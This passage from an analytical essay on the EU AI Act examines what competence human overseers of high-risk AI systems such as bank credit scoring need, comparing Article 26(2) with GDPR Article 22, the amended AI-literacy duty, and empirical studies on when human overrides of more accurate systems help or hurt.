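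The third standard is the system's own ability. On this view, a person is competent to oversee a system only if she can tell when it is wrong, which she can't do reliably if its judgment is better than hers and she has no information that it lacks. The standard would then rise with every improvement in the software, so a bank officer who was competent before an update might not be competent after it. Eventually no one would be competent to oversee the most accurate systems, and the Act would forbid them.

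The best textual support for this reading is Article 14(5), because people who must "verify" a match presumably have to be able to tell whether it is right. However, that rule applies to only one kind of system, and the Act never compares an overseer's accuracy with the system's.

The most defensible reading combines the task, which the recital points to, with the risk, which under Article 14(3) determines how demanding that task has to be. On this reading the officer doesn't have to outperform the system, but the bank can't give her a token task. No court has ruled on the point, and the Commission could still take a different view in its guidelines.

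### The older test in data protection law

European regulators faced a similar problem under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company could try to escape this restriction by having someone click "approve", so the European data protection authorities' joint guidelines require oversight to be more than "a token gesture". The person who carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Spanish authority (AEPD) repeats this test in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*.

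| | Article 22 GDPR | Article 26(2) AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Use of high-risk AI systems |
| What the person needs | Authority and competence to change the decision (from the guidelines) | Competence, training, authority and support (from the article) |
| If the person falls short | The decision counts as solely automated and needs a legal exception, such as explicit consent | The deployer is in breach |
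| Maximum fine for a large firm | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

A competent reviewer takes the decision out of Article 22 of the GDPR, but has no such effect under the AI Act. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (Data Protection Report, 2026) notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, putting a person in the process doesn't change whether a system is high-risk. The bank's system therefore stays high-risk even with the competent overseer that the Act requires for such systems.

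The GDPR reviewer has to be able to change a decision about one person, while the AI Act overseer also has to monitor how the system operates. The veteran loan officer comes closer to meeting the GDPR standard than the data scientist does, because she can decide the hop farmer's application on its merits. But the Dutch authority expects her to understand, at least in general terms, how the algorithm reaches its results, and without that understanding she doesn't fully meet either standard.

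The Dutch draft also includes the question of whether assessors could make the decision without the algorithm. This tests independence, and an officer can pass while making more mistakes than the system. The GDPR test therefore doesn't require the human to be the better judge, which weakly supports reading "competence" in the AI Act the same way. The support is weak because the authorities wrote their guidelines to catch sham reviews and were not thinking mainly about systems that outperform the reviewer.

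The authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, 2025). Two weeks later it told the Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, that selecting a taxpayer as a risk may have significant consequences only after meaningful human intervention (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). In its response, the Belastingdienst acknowledged the authority's concern that such intervention did not always take place, or that the Belastingdienst had not yet been able to show that it did. A bank should expect the same demand for evidence under the AI Act.

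### Who is at fault when nobody suitable exists

If competent people exist and the bank hasn't hired, trained or freed them for the work, the bank is at fault. Article 26(2) contains no exception for a shortage of candidates. Lawmakers could have qualified the duty, as they did in Article 10, which requires training data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible". A bank that can't find a suitable overseer therefore can't lawfully use the system until it finds one.

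The fault may begin with the provider. If the software company sells a scoring system whose output no loan officer could interpret, with instructions that leave out its main weaknesses, it has breached Article 14 before the bank recruits anyone. The bank would also be in breach if it used the system, because it would still lack a competent overseer. If nobody could oversee the system effectively, the provider should not have sold it and the bank should not have switched it on. But this last conclusion holds only if effective oversight requires more than the task reading demands.

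A bank can become the provider without planning to. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. A bank that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to score loan applicants has repurposed it in this way, so it must design the system for human oversight as well as assign people to oversee it. The original developer must cooperate, including by sharing known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

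Under Article 99, in the text given by Osborne Clarke, providers and deployers who breach their obligations face the same maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps, the lower figure applies, so a small lender with a turnover of €20 million risks at most €600,000. Member states decide whether and to what extent public authorities can be fined.

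These are maximums, and Article 99 requires authorities to weigh several factors when they set the amount, including the number of people affected, whether the breach was intentional or negligent, any money the firm saved by it, and the firm's degree of responsibility in light of the measures it took. A bank that searched hard for competent overseers but received misleading instructions from its supplier would have a strong argument for a small fine, unlike one that gave the job to untrained temporary staff to save on salaries. Authorities must also take into account fines that others have already imposed for the same conduct. This matters because a token reviewer can put a bank in breach of both the GDPR and the AI Act.

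Under Article 79, if a market surveillance authority evaluates a risky system and finds that it doesn't comply, the authority must require the responsible firm to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. For a lender that has built its whole loan process around the system's scores, that might be worse than a €600,000 fine.

Articles 14 and 26 place duties on providers and deployers, and a loan officer who oversees a system for her bank is neither. The bank may still discipline her under employment law, but it can't pass its own duty on to her by naming her as the overseer.

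## AI literacy and how it differs from competence to oversee

Recital 91 makes AI literacy part of an overseer's competence, but the course a bank runs for Article 4 probably won't also satisfy Article 26(2). The 2026 amendment widened the difference between the two duties.

### What the Act means by AI literacy

Article 3(56), in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, defines AI literacy as the ability "to make an informed deployment of AI systems" and an awareness of how AI can help and harm people. The definition covers providers, deployers and affected persons, and what each needs to know depends on their rights and obligations. A loan applicant might need to know that a system scored her and that she can ask for an explanation, while the company that built the system would need to know, among other things, how a credit model can discriminate.

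Article 4 is narrower than the Act's definition of AI literacy because it leaves out affected persons. For example, it does not require a bank to teach its applicants about AI.

The definition is mostly about deciding whether and how to use AI. It doesn't mention monitoring a system, spotting a wrong output or overriding one, which are the abilities that Article 14(4) lists for overseers. Recital 20, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy the Commission's pointers on building your programme* (2025), sets the modest goal of giving people "the necessary notions" to make informed decisions.

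A new employee could become AI literate in this sense after a good one-day course. She would know that the bank's scores come from patterns in past loans, that such patterns can put some groups at a disadvantage, and that the bank must tell applicants about the system. She still couldn't judge whether a hop farmer with an empty account in August is a good credit risk.

### From "ensure" to "support"

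The 2026 amendment rewrote Article 4 but did not change the definition of AI literacy. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal would have removed the literacy duty from companies altogether.

| | Original Article 4 | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Article 4 since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers and deployers | The Commission and member states | Providers and deployers |
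| What they must do | Take measures to ensure AI literacy "to their best extent" | "Encourage" providers and deployers to ensure AI literacy | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
| Level of literacy | "Sufficient" | "Sufficient", but not binding on companies | No specific level that they must guarantee for any individual |
| Help from public bodies | Not mentioned | Encouragement only | The Commission and member states must support companies, and the Commission must publish practical examples |

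The Commission wanted to keep the standard and drop the duty, and the Parliament and the Council did the reverse. All three versions call for companies to tailor their measures to the staff and the setting, so a bank that shows the same ten-minute video to its marketing team and its loan officers would still have trouble defending itself.

Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 4 AI Literacy* (2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance software, reports that lawyers see the change as a move from an obligation of result to an obligation of effort. I think this exaggerates the change. The original text already required organisations only to take measures to their best extent, so a bank whose officer learned nothing from a good course was not clearly in breach. But the measures had to aim at a sufficient level of AI literacy, and an authority could ask whether the bank was aiming high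 enough for an officer who relies on credit scores all day. Now the bank can comply even if its measures leave her with a weak grasp of the system, as long as they suit her job and help her learn.

The Commission's main reasons for its proposal were that a single duty was ineffective, because it could not suit every kind of organisation, and that it burdened smaller companies. In recital 8 of the amendment, the European Parliament and Council kept the point about smaller companies but, instead of calling the duty ineffective, wrote that "stringent obligations" to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit all providers and deployers. Both texts add that AI literacy should be a strategic priority for companies whatever the law requires.

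"Stringent" is a strange word for a duty that had no defined level and required only best efforts. The evidence for changing it was thin. The Commission received hundreds of responses to consultations on its wider package of digital reforms and surveyed 106 small and medium-sized companies. But it did no impact assessment, because it considered the changes technical and saw no real alternatives to compare. When it proposed to remove the duty, Article 4 had applied for less than ten months and no authority had begun to enforce it. Neither recital cites evidence about whether the duty had improved anyone's understanding of AI.

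The complaint about burdens is more convincing for a three-person design studio that uses a chatbot than for a bank that scores borrowers with AI. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, from the European think tank interface, also describes the softer wording as an accommodation for smaller companies that saw a uniform standard as disproportionate.

### What the Commission and the Board expect

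The most detailed official guidance is the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers first published in 2025. The Commission says organisations should, at a minimum, give staff a general understanding of AI and consider their own role as provider or deployer and the risks of the systems they use. They should then design their measures around that analysis. The Commission does not require a certificate, a particular course or an AI officer, and an internal record of training is enough. It also says organisations have no duty to measure what their employees know.

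Even so, the Commission expects some content to be specific. A company whose staff use ChatGPT to write advertisements should tell them about hallucination, the tendency of such systems to produce false statements that sound right. A person who reviews an AI tool's output needs skills targeted to that tool.

In its 2025 answers, the Commission also distinguishes literacy from competence. It says that just asking staff to read the instructions for use might not be enough, and cites Article 26, which requires deployers of high-risk systems to ensure that staff are trained to handle the system and carry out oversight. It also says that people with a degree or experience in AI development will normally count as AI literate without further measures, depending on the tool and their qualifications. So the data scientist who maintains the bank's scoring system would probably satisfy Article 4 already,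 but he would still be a poor choice to oversee farm loans on his own.

The Commission updated the answers on 27 July 2026, the day the amendment took effect. Clemens (2026), in *EU AI Act Article 4*, quotes the new version, and its passages on certificates, training records and penalties match the earlier ones. Clemens, who runs a platform for freelancers, concludes that a one-person business needs only a one-page note on how it uses AI and a short record of what its owner has learned. That sounds right for someone who drafts client proposals with a chatbot, and it shows how little Article 4 can require in simple cases.

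The new Article 4 requires the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member state representatives, to adopt recommendations that help the Commission and the member states promote AI literacy, including common objectives. The article sets no deadline. The recommendations are addressed to public authorities, so they won't bind a bank. According to Recital 8, the authorities could draw on existing frameworks, including the Digital Competence Framework for Citizens and a framework for AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. Neither is meant for people who oversee high-risk systems. The Commission's guidelines on the high-risk requirements are more likely to help the loan officer, because the Commission has said they will touch on literacy when they discuss human oversight.

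### Enforcement and penalties

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 4. In Germany, the authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which also runs a help desk for small businesses.

The penalty for breaching Article 4 is less clear. The provision in Article 99 that sets the €15 million ceiling for breaches of Article 26 does not list Article 4. Secure Privacy reports that commentators disagree about the consequences. Some think the €15 million tier applies anyway, some think poor literacy only increases the penalty for another breach, and others think national law decides. The last reading seems the strongest, because Article 99 names the articles its tier covers and the Commission says in its answers that penalties for breaches of Article 4 will rest on national laws. If this is right, the same failure could lead to different fines in Austria and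 Spain, while the ceiling for breaching Article 26(2) is the same across the Union.

Authorities may rarely enforce Article 4 on its own. Ropes & Gray's *Five Takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As* reports that a commissioner at the Irish regulator suggested this at a public event. The Commission says a penalty is more likely if there is proof that a lack of training or guidance caused an incident. An authority would probably look at a bank's training records after something had gone wrong with its loans.

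People who suffer harm can also sue under national law, although the AI Act gives them no right to compensation. The amendment probably made such claims harder. Before it, a rejected loan applicant could have argued that the bank had not done its best to bring the loan officer to a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now she would have to show that the bank's measures did not really support the officer's learning, which is difficult if the bank can produce plenty of course materials.

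### Where the minimum for overseers comes from now

Under the original Article 4, one could argue that a loan officer overseeing a credit-scoring system needed a high level of AI literacy, because "sufficient" depended on her job and on the people she affected. The amended Article 4 no longer sets a minimum for anyone, so requirements for overseers have to come from Article 26(2), which the amendment did not change.

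Until Article 26(2) begins to apply to the bank in December 2027, the AI Act requires the bank to support the officer's literacy but does not require her to reach any particular level. The GDPR's test for meaningful human review still applies to decisions that fall under it.

One could reasonably object that the softer wording will also weaken Article 26(2), since courts try to read a law as a coherent whole. Recital 91 says that overseers need "an adequate level" of AI literacy, and it would be odd if companies did not have to guarantee any level under the Act but could be fined under it because an overseer's level was too low. A small lender could add that recital 8 was written with companies like it in mind.

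But the two duties cover different people. Article 4 applies to everyone at the bank who uses AI, including people who are slow to learn or not interested, and no employer can promise that all of them will understand it. Article 26(2) requires the bank to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence. If an officer lacks it, the bank can still meet this duty by training her further or giving the job to someone else.

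The wording also supports this reading, because the sentence in Article 4 that removes the guarantee begins with "This obligation", which limits it to the duty in that article. The explanatory memorandum to the Commission's proposal also stated that "training obligations for high-risk deployers remain", although the proposal would have removed companies' literacy duty completely. The memorandum is not law, and the Parliament and the Council adopted a different text. But if overseer training was meant to survive the proposal, it is hard to see why the milder adopted text would weaken it.

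I expect the objection to fail as a reading of the law, but the amendment may still leave the minimum in Article 26(2) vague for longer. Under the old text, national authorities would have started working out in August 2026 what a "sufficient level" meant for different jobs, and they could have used the answers when they began checking overseers in December 2027. Now they have little reason to do that work. A bank that wants to know what "adequate" means for a loan officer will have to wait for the Commission's guidelines or the first disputes.

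### Whether literacy makes people good overseers

All this matters less if AI literacy does little for oversight. The most direct test so far is a randomised trial with doctors, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025). Its participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. That is far more training than most employers are likely to offer under Article 4.

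Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual medical resources. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group was which scored the answers for the quality of the diagnostic reasoning.

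| | Unaltered advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (95% interval 10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw good advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those, its physicians correctly diagnosed only about 62% of the cases with bad advice. So the training did not protect them from the errors.

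According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some may have avoided the errors by not consulting it. A loan officer who finds a score at the top of every file can't avoid seeing it.

The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every physician had taken it. An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation, because all 60 of its physicians had also had AI training. Qazi and colleagues didn't include a group without AI advice, so their results don't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. The advice was wrong in half of the cases the second group saw. Someone overseeing a system that makes fewer mistakes than she does would see errors much less often, which may make them harder to catch.

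The other well-known result is less damaging to AI literacy than it seems. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people in the United States 20 logical reasoning problems from the law school admission test and required them to prompt ChatGPT-4o at least once for each problem. They solved 13.0 on average, compared with 9.5 for 3,543 people in an earlier study who worked without AI, but they thought they had solved 16.5. A second study with 452 people, which paid participants for judging their own performance accurately, found the same pattern.

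Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants to rate their own AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire, and reported that people with more technical knowledge judged their own performance less accurately. The correlation between self-rated technical understanding and overestimation was 0.21, so technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Fernandes and colleagues call the correlations small and advise caution. The other two parts of the questionnaire, on critical appraisal and practical use, had no statistically significant link with overestimation.

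Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the test, so some who believed they had done well may have rated their knowledge of AI more highly. In that case, overconfidence would have raised their literacy scores, rather than literacy making them overconfident. Self-ratings have problems more generally. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a literacy workshop for students who then used a language model on a science task. Their ratings of their own knowledge and habits did not predict how they managed the tool or how well they did.

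Another result from Fernandes and colleagues matters more for oversight. After each problem, participants rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100, averaging 82 for correct answers and 77 for wrong ones. For a randomly chosen right and wrong answer from the same person, the right one would have the higher rating only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. None of the three parts of the literacy questionnaire was significantly related to this ability. So people who considered themselves AI literate were no better at sensing which of their AI-assisted answers were wrong, and an overseer needs a very similar ability when deciding whether to override a score.

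The comparison with overseers is loose. The participants were members of the public solving puzzles outside their field, and they rated their own final answers instead of checking a machine's answers. A loan officer, by contrast, has years of experience with borrowers, and the bank can give her feedback on how past loans turned out.

Some evidence also favours training. The students' workshop changed how they used the language model more clearly than it changed how they rated themselves. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study of an AI assistant that listens to simulated consultations, cites recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models when they also receive literacy training. But an overseer must also reject bad advice, and doctors who gain more from good advice are not necessarily better at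 that.

Research on teaching the second skill is at an early stage. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through cases with a chatbot. It calls the evidence on automation bias at that stage of training limited. For now, a bank can't assume that a literacy course will teach its loan officers to catch wrong scores, and it won't learn much by asking them afterwards how well they understand the system.

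## When a system outperforms the expert, and what the expert can still add

A loan officer's power to override a score is useful only if she is sometimes right when the system is wrong. How often that happens depends on how the two compare, and a system can be "better than the expert" in several ways.

### What it means to outperform an expert

A system outperforms an expert when it makes fewer errors on average on the same task and the same kind of cases, but it can still be worse than the expert at part of the job. Suppose a bank tests its scoring system on 1,000 past loans, 900 to salaried borrowers and 100 to self-employed ones. The system predicts correctly for 873 of the salaried borrowers but only 77 of the self-employed, so it is right 95% of the time overall. The loan officer is right 85% of the time with both groups. If she decided the self-employed cases and the bank followed the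 system on the rest, 958 predictions would be right, more than either would get right alone. The overall averages don't show this, so the bank needs to measure accuracy by group.

Test results may also differ from performance in daily use. The system may do worse once the economy changes or the bank starts lending to a new sort of customer. The officer may do better, because she can ring the applicant's employer or ask a colleague. A test that gives the officer and the system the same file takes away one of her main advantages.

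Whether a system outperforms the expert depends on which expert is tested. The same system could do better than a newly qualified loan officer but worse than one with 25 years in farm lending. Article 26(2) concerns the people a particular deployer assigns, so the useful comparison for a bank is with its own officers in their usual working conditions. Published comparisons are at best a rough guide to how the system would perform against those officers.

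### Whether anyone learns the right answer

Counting errors requires knowing the right answer, which a lender learns when the borrower repays or defaults. A bank that has tested its system and its officers on the same loans can therefore tell which predicts default better, but only for the kind of applicant it approves, because it never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid.

Outcomes are harder to judge in recruitment. An employer finds out whether the people it hired stayed, but it usually has only a manager's opinion of how well they did, and it doesn't learn how the people it rejected would have done.

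No later event shows what grade an essay should have received, so the best yardstick is probably a mark agreed by a panel of senior examiners. A system may match the panel more often than an ordinary examiner does. That is useful to know, but if the panel and the system both undervalue a student's original argument, the system's mark still counts as correct.

Asylum claims are the hardest case. If an official grants a claim, nobody learns whether the claimant would have faced persecution at home. If the official refuses it, the state that sent the claimant back will rarely find out what happened to her. Developers can only test such a system against past decisions, and one that matches 95% of them has learned to decide as officials did, including their mistakes. Nobody can show whether an official who departs from its recommendation is adding errors or removing them. For essays and asylum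 claims, a company can fairly say that its system is faster or more consistent than people, but it can't say, as a lender can, that its system is more accurate.

### Where systems already do better

The clearest comparisons come from medicine, because researchers can use cases with a known diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science*, announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), that tested MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents to work like a panel of doctors. The hard part of the test consists of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the study's preprint, explains that the cases unfold step by step, and whoever is making the diagnosis decides which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to an answer.

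According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the hard cases. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

AI systems also outperformed clinicians in other recent comparisons, though by smaller margins. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model beat physicians on emergency room cases. LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection* reports a similar result for DeepRare, a system for diagnosing rare diseases.

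| Cases | System | Doctors | Who the doctors were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases (Microsoft) | 83% | 36% | Generalists working alone, with reference materials |
| Typical emergency cases (Microsoft) | 80% | 47% | Generalists working alone |
| Emergency room cases (OpenAI model) | 67% | 55% | Physicians; close-to-correct answers also counted |
| 163 difficult cases (DeepRare) | 64.4% | 54.6% | Five doctors, each with over ten years' practice |

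Microsoft didn't compare its system with specialists or teams, who usually handle cases as hard as these. It also didn't measure patient outcomes, because the cases were simulations. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will use MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with the physicians'. For now, the results on simulated cases strongly support the claim that the system beats a generalist working alone on written cases, but they don't show how it compares with a hospital's own cardiologist.

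Much of the lead seems to come from the underlying language model rather than from Microsoft's panel arrangement. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site Internetua, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases by itself, with a short prompt. On the emergency cases, the newer GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the panel. So a hospital doesn't need a specialised product to have software that beats its generalists on a test like this one.

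The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm and randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then judged every interview, along with a standardised test, and decided whom to hire. Contrary to professional recruiters' predictions, the AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of people still in the job after 30 days by 17%.

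A rise in offers alone would prove little, since a worse interviewer might make everyone look good. The retention figure is more persuasive. If the number of people who started rose by 18% and the number still employed after thirty days rose by 17%, new hires were about as likely to stay as before. By that measure, the firm found more workers who were suitable without lowering its standard, though thirty days is a short time.

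The AI agents didn't choose whom to hire. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel describe them as a technology for collecting information. The experiment shows that they did this better than the recruiters they replaced, but not that they would have made better hiring decisions. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review the notes from AI interviews, and that technical glitches disrupted about 7% of those interviews.

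### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose every loan application has a right answer, approve or refuse. The system gets it right 95% of the time and the officer 85%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning she is equally likely to be wrong whether the system is right or wrong. In 1,000 applications, the expected numbers are as follows.

| | Officer right | Officer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
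| System right | 807.5 | 142.5 | 950 |
| System wrong | 42.5 | 7.5 | 50 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The officer and the system disagree in 185 cases, and the system is right in 142.5 of those, or 77%. If the officer overrides the system whenever she disagrees, the final decisions are her own and 85% are right. If she never overrides it, 95% are right. If she could override it only when it was wrong, 99.25% would be right, and the only errors left would be the 7.5 that both make.

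A person who is clearly worse than the system could therefore remove most of its errors, but she could also add more than three times as many as she removes. Whether her overrides help depends on how well she chooses among the 185 disagreements. If she overrides a share *c* of the 42.5 wrong outputs and a share *r* of the 142.5 correct ones, she removes more errors than she adds only if 42.5 × *c* is larger than 142.5 × *r*, so *c* must be more than about 3.4 times *r*.

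If she reverses 60% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones, accuracy rises to 96.1%. If she reverses the same share of wrong outputs but 30% of the correct ones, it falls to 93.3%. She catches about 25 errors either way, so a bank that counted only those would think her equally useful in both cases.

The required ratio rises quickly as the system improves. If the system is right 99% of the time and the officer stays at 85%, they disagree in 157 cases, and the system is right in 148.5 of them. To improve on the system alone, she has to reverse its errors at more than 17 times the rate at which she reverses its correct outputs. The ratio also rises if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the 95% system and the 85% officer are both wrong in 25 cases instead of 7.5. Perfect overriding then yields only 97.5% accuracy, and the required ratio goes from 3.4 to 5. An officer who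 learned from the same past loans that trained the system may be in this position.

How often the officer is right can also depend heavily on which of them would refuse the applicant. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 applicants would repay, and that the system and the officer are each as accurate with applicants who would repay as with those who would not. The system then wrongly refuses 45 applicants who would repay, and the officer would approve about 38 of them. It rightly refuses 95 who would not repay, and she would approve about 14 of those. So when the system refuses someone she would approve, she is right nearly three times in four. When it approves someone she would refuse, she is right about 4 times in 132.

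If she reversed every refusal she disagreed with and left every approval alone, about 974 decisions would be right, compared with the system's 950. She wouldn't need any special ability to sense which scores are wrong. The rule works because good applicants are so common that it takes two independent opinions to outweigh the presumption that someone will repay. The bank may still dislike the rule, because 14 defaults can cost more than 38 sound loans earn. But Article 14 is meant to protect people's rights as well as their health and safety, and a wrong refusal is more likely than a wrong approval to harm an applicant.

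All of this assumes that the officer forms her own view. If she reads the score first and it influences her opinion, her errors are no longer independent of the system's and the gains shrink.

### What happens when people override

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, the business school where the work was done, combinations did best on creating content and on tasks where people outperform the AI, neither of which describes lending decisions made with a superior system.

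Comparing joint decisions with the better of the human or the AI alone sets a demanding standard. The officer who brings accuracy down from 95% to 93.3% fails by that measure, yet applicants are much better off than when she decided alone at 85%. *Human oversight of AI*, by psychologists writing in In-Mind, likewise reports that where AI exceeds human expertise, joint decisions may be slightly better than purely human ones, but human involvement tends to make them less accurate than the AI alone. A deployer that adds a system to an existing lending desk will probably see accuracy improve, and may never notice that staff overrides are reducing the gain.

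Most of these experiments used artificial settings, and all predate mid-2024. The best evidence from real decisions concerns American judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where an algorithm predicts the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and recommends release or detention. The judges often overrule it.

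Comparing the judges with the algorithm is hard for the same reason as in lending, since nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues got round this by relying on the almost random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release many more of the defendants at a given risk level, so their cases help to show how those whom stricter judges detain would have behaved. The researchers used this to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that judges didn't look unskilled merely for being lenient. A bank that assigns applications to its officers in rotation could try something similar.

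Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% of all judges made override decisions no better than random. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it.

These skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference seems to have been their use of information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put far more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges put far more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also read too much into an out-of-state address, and tended to detain low-risk defendants after a case in which someone else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.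 A loan officer would make the same kind of mistake by turning down sound applicants for two weeks after one large default.

This fits the case of the hop farmer whose account is empty until the brewers pay. An officer who asks to see the contract adds a fact the system lacks, which can improve the decision even if she is much worse than the system at weighing the facts they share. If she only feels uneasy about the same income and payment history the system used, the judges' record suggests that she should leave the score alone.

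The two groups of judges had similar years of experience, so a bank that appoints its most senior officer as overseer, as it naturally would, may not get a more skilled one. The only notable difference in background was that the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. These were judges in one city using one algorithm, so the results may not apply to credit officers, but there is a parallel in recruitment. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that managers who often overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse hires.

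Pooling several opinions has produced more encouraging results. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* summarises a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than medical professionals or AI alone, because people and machines make different kinds of errors, which partly cancel out.

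Requiring two officers to agree before overriding the system can improve accuracy even when letting one officer override it doesn't. Suppose two officers, each right 85% of the time, assess every application independently, and the bank overrides the 95% system only when both disagree with it. In 1,000 cases they would correct it about 36 times and wrongly reverse it about 21 times, raising accuracy to about 96.5%. But as with two people checking the same face match, the officers' mistakes will partly coincide, and the bank has to pay for both.

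### When the more accurate system discriminates

Error counts leave out much of the purpose of oversight. A system can predict loan defaults better than its overseer partly because it uses a person's gender or nationality, and an overseer could object to that without being good at predicting defaults.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals do object. They recruited 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices, each between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The professionals' pay depended on how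 many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved or how much that applicant had repaid.

Some participants made decisions without AI. Others used a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. In the lending task, the generic system was right 91.7% of the time and the fair one 84.5%, so a bank choosing on accuracy alone would have chosen the discriminatory system. The accuracy gap in hiring was almost the same. Both lending figures may be too high because the researchers had no separate data for a final test.

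Participants knew whether they had the generic system or the fair one. The researchers told those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how much an applicant's gender had raised or lowered the grade. They still followed its advice as often as others followed the fair system's, which was 55% of the time according to a conference abstract on the same experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues. With two applicants to choose from, choosing at random would match the system's advice about half the time, so participants were hardly deferring to it. But their independence didn't stop the discrimination. Some participants with the fair system overrode it to suit their own preferences, and it reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians tended to prefer Italians.

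Lack of understanding can't explain much of this, because the screen displayed the problem. Incentives may explain more, since the experiment paid participants for picking strong performers, much as a sales bonus would. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation.

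A bank could write that guidance in a few sentences. An officer should override a score when she has relevant information about the applicant that the system lacks, and state what it is. If a score seems to depend on gender or nationality, she should also report it to whoever can have the system changed or switched off, because correcting one file doesn't help the other applicants the system has marked down.

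## Whether an expert can spot the errors of a better system

Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that engineers in process plants install an automatic control system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. Point (a) of Article 14(4) puts the loan officer in much the same position, since she is expected to monitor a system that predicts default better than she does.

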